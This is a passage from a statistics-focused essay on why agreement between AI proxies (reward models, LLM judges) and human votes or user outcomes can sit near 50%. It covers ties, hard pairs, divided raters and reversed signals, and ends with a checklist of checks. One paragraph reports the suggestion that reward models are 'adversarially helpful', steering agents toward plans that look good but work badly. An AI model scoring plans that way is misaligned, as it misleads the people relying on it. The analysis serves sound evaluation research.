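If two plans help people equally, the winner is labeled at random and every proxy will agree with the label half the time. Balepur and colleagues argue that their plans did differ, because when they sorted each pair into a better and a worse plan by users' average results, they found a clear gap in accuracy and time. But sorting by results creates a gap even between equally helpful plans. If both had a true success rate of 70% and eight people tried each, the luckier plan would lead by about 18 points on average. A fair test would use half the users to decide which plan is better and the other half to measure the gap.

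Reward models do little to identify such pairs, because they almost never give two answers the same score. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the probability a 2024 Skywork reward model gave to the answer it scored higher averaged 84% where annotators agreed on a winner and 76% where most of them judged the pair a tie.

Pairs that have a better answer but are hard to judge also lower agreement. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. It scores 87% on a collection in which 80% of pairs are easy, but the same judge scores 55% if researchers keep only the hard pairs.

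Researchers can tell hard pairs from equal ones by giving the raters more time, better tools or a reference solution. This should raise agreement on hard pairs and leave it near 50% on equal pairs. Researchers can also use a stronger rater. In tests by Norman and colleagues on the difficult answer pairs in JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the right answer 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 96% of the time, which suggests the pairs were hard for GPT-4o rather than equal.

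Selection is sometimes sensible, as long as researchers correct for it afterwards. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) tested an automatic judge against human labels on 168 images. It sampled equal numbers from each level of the judge's scores so that easy cases wouldn't dominate, then reweighted the results to estimate the judge's average bias.

The plan study selected questions by their difficulty for GPT-4o, not by how much the two plans differed. Near-equal plans are therefore the greater concern, especially since one model wrote both plans in each pair, with speed and correctness as the goals for both.

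### Raters who disagree with one another

A divided vote can mean that most people found both answers acceptable, or that two groups wanted opposite things. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) separates three sources of variation in ratings: raters interpret a task differently, they make careless errors, and they must pick a single option even when they think more than one is reasonable.

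When people must choose one of two options, an even split can hide a difference in how many people find each one acceptable. Suppose 30% of people find only plan A acceptable, 10% find only plan B acceptable, and 60% would accept either. If two-thirds of that last group choose B because it is shorter, A gets 30% + 20% of the votes and B gets 10% + 40%. The vote is tied, although three times as many people reject B as reject A.

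Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. In the example, 90% of people would mark A and 70% would mark B. They tested how this affects the choice of judge, using ratings of toxic language and five commercial language models. The judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is more subjective than correctness, so the loss could be much smaller on maths.

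Real differences in taste are common too. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets of human preferences on mostly open-ended requests and found conflicting votes on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of these conflicts that they read, answer length played a part in 38% and 44%, and errors in an answer in only 14% and 24%. One request asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and a reader could reasonably want either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

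Asking the same raters to vote twice can distinguish opposing preferences from guessing. If half of all raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time and the other half choose the shorter one 90% of the time, two raters picked at random agree on 50% of pairs, the same rate as coin flips. But if each rater voted twice on a pair without remembering the first vote, the two votes would match 82% of the time. If the answers were equally good and raters had no such preferences, the repeat votes would match only about 50% of the time.

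### A shared signal behind low agreement

Even when individuals barely agree with one another, their combined votes can show a clear preference. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) showed 288 people pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and asked which was more persuasive. Each person judged ten of the 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 votes. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini, as the judge, matched the majority on 72% of the pairs.

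Both figures can be true because the majorities were modest, averaging 65% of the votes. On a pair that splits 65 to 35, two random people agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%. A judge that sides with the majority on 72% of such pairs would match a single voter only 57% of the time. A researcher with one vote per pair would therefore conclude that the judge was barely better than chance. With 58 voters, a pair that truly splits 65 to 35 gives the same majority about 99 times out of 100.

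The judge's 72% comes from only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points. Persuasiveness also has no correct answers to check against. Other tasks show the same pattern. In the image study, pairs of annotators gave the same label 58% of the time (chance was about 35%, because there were more than two labels), while the judge matched the majority of four annotators 68% of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders of texts and found that replacing single coders with the majority of three raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average.

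Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that a judge can look as good as a person simply because people disagree. When two people choose opposite options, a random third choice has to match one of them, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

Their remedy is to group items by how much people agreed. In one dataset, people and Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the 16% of items that divided people most, pairs of people agreed 60% of the time and Claude matched the majority 61% of the time. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, Claude gave a different answer 11% of the time. The overall average hides these errors, which matter most because people had no doubt about the answer.

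The pattern is less clear in preference data. Elangovan and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench that had at least three human ratings, covering three match-ups between models. If we pool their figures, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 40 of the 51 pairs where raters were unanimous (78%) and 39 of the 59 where they were divided (66%). But in the match-up between Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched the majority more often on the divided pairs. With so few pairs in each group, this could be chance.

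### Do users' own results settle the matter?

Balepur and colleagues found that users did about as well with the plan they had voted against as with the one they had chosen. This result is a good reply to several of these objections, because opposing groups and unreliable labels can't explain it.

The comparison does depend on how much the plans differ, though. If the better plan raises the success rate by g points, and a user picks it with probability p, then the expected advantage of the chosen plan over the rejected one is

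g × (2p − 1).

A user who is right 80% of the time gains 18 points if the plans differ by 30 points, but 6 points if they differ by 10. A user who is right 60% of the time gains 2 points if the plans differ by 10.

The study had roughly 2,800 attempts that followed a vote, or about 700 with each kind of plan on each topic. If users succeeded 75% of the time, the difference in success rate between chosen and rejected plans would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The study relied on whether confidence intervals overlapped, a less sensitive test because two such intervals can overlap even when the difference is 6 points. Repeated attempts by the same user would widen the margins.

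These rough numbers make it unlikely that users were good at choosing between plans that differed greatly in quality, but users may have been moderately good at choosing between plans of similar quality. If the plans were that similar, choosing the worse one made little difference to users' results. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's. For these plans, a developer could not have relied on votes to improve users' results much, but it remains unclear whether the votes and the results are unrelated.

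### Agreement well below 50%

A proxy that matches a two-way label 35% of the time is as informative as one that matches it 65% of the time, because reversing its verdicts would give 65% agreement. The clearest example of agreement below 50% in the plan study is between reward models and agent success, which agreed 35% to 43% of the time across six models and two topics. The lowest figure, for Nemotron on trivia, is 52 matches out of 150 (p ≈ 0.0002), which remains significant after correcting for all 12 comparisons.

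The most mundane explanation is a reversed label, which a third signal can help to check. Agent success agreed with measured helpfulness on more than half of the questions in both topics, and every reward model agreed with users' votes more than half the time. It is therefore unlikely that the helpfulness results or the votes were entirely reversed, although the fitted model could still have reversed a few individual plans.

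Alternatively, both signals may respond to the same feature in opposite ways. Suppose a reward model picks the longer plan in 75% of pairs, while the agent does better with the shorter plan in 70%. If nothing else connects them, they agree on 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70, or 40% of pairs. Plan length may have worked this way on trivia. Researchers could test this by recalculating agreement on pairs where both plans have the same number of steps. If it rises to about 50%, length was the cause. On maths, step count predicted neither signal, so the low agreement there needs another explanation.

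Balepur and colleagues suggest that reward models may be "adversarially helpful" to agents, steering them towards plans that look good but work badly. The figures fit that description for this agent, which ran on GPT-4o and had to finish each step before seeing the next. This evidence alone doesn't justify reversing the scores, because an agent that reads the whole plan first might lose less time on extra steps, and the relationship could then disappear.

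### When a proxy is right about the large differences

Raw agreement gives every pair the same weight. But choosing the wrong plan matters very little if the two plans are nearly equal, and a lot if one of them leads most people to a wrong answer.

In an invented example, two proxies each choose one plan from each of 100 pairs. The plans' success rates differ by 1 point in 80 of the pairs and by 40 points in the other 20.

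| Proxy | Right on the 80 close pairs | Right on the 20 large differences | Agreement | Average gain over a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 19 | 59% | 3.6 points |
| Second | 50 | 10 | 60% | 0.1 points |

The first proxy captures most of the 4.4 points that a perfect choice would bring, while the second is nearly useless despite slightly higher agreement. Labels based on eight or nine users also obscure the first proxy's strength, because they will often be wrong on close pairs and make the results there nearly random.

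A better measure is the success rate with the plan the proxy prefers minus the success rate with the other plan. The users' own results already account for the size of the difference between plans, because a large difference affects the averages more than a small one. If individual voters had been right mainly when the plans differed a lot, they should have done noticeably better with the plans they chose. In the basketball problem, most voters chose the plan with a 30% success rate.

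Researchers could run the same calculation for the LLM judge and the six reward models. Users received their plans at random, so researchers would only need to sort the 4,388 recorded attempts by whether each model preferred the plan the user received. A model with 57% agreement could turn out to be worth using or to add nothing.

### A checklist for a figure near 50%

The order below puts the cheapest checks first. The later ones need new data.

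1. Run a few pairs with an obvious winner through both signals. If one of them consistently picks the loser, look for a reversed label.
2. Count the ties and recalculate without them. If the figure moves far from 50%, report how often each signal ties as well as how often the two agree.
3. Calculate the 95% interval and correct for the number of comparisons. If the interval includes both 50% and a rate that would make the proxy useful, the study needs more pairs.
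4. Recalculate agreement on the pairs with the largest differences in outcome, choosing them with one half of the users and scoring them with the other. Then compare average outcomes with the plans the proxy prefers and the plans it rejects.
5. Collect the label again from different people. Use the match rate to estimate how often the label is right, and compare the observed agreement with the most that a perfect proxy could achieve.
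6. Ask raters to mark every answer they find acceptable. If most of them mark both, the pairs are too close to test a proxy.
7. Give raters a reference solution or more time, and try the signals on pairs that nobody selected for difficulty. If agreement rises, the original pairs were hard.
8. Ask some raters the same question twice. If they agree with themselves much more often than with each other, look for groups with different needs and analyse each group separately.
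9. If agreement is still near 50% on pairs with a clear difference and a repeatable label, conclude that the signals track different things. Then change one feature at a time, such as length or wording, to find out what each one responds to.
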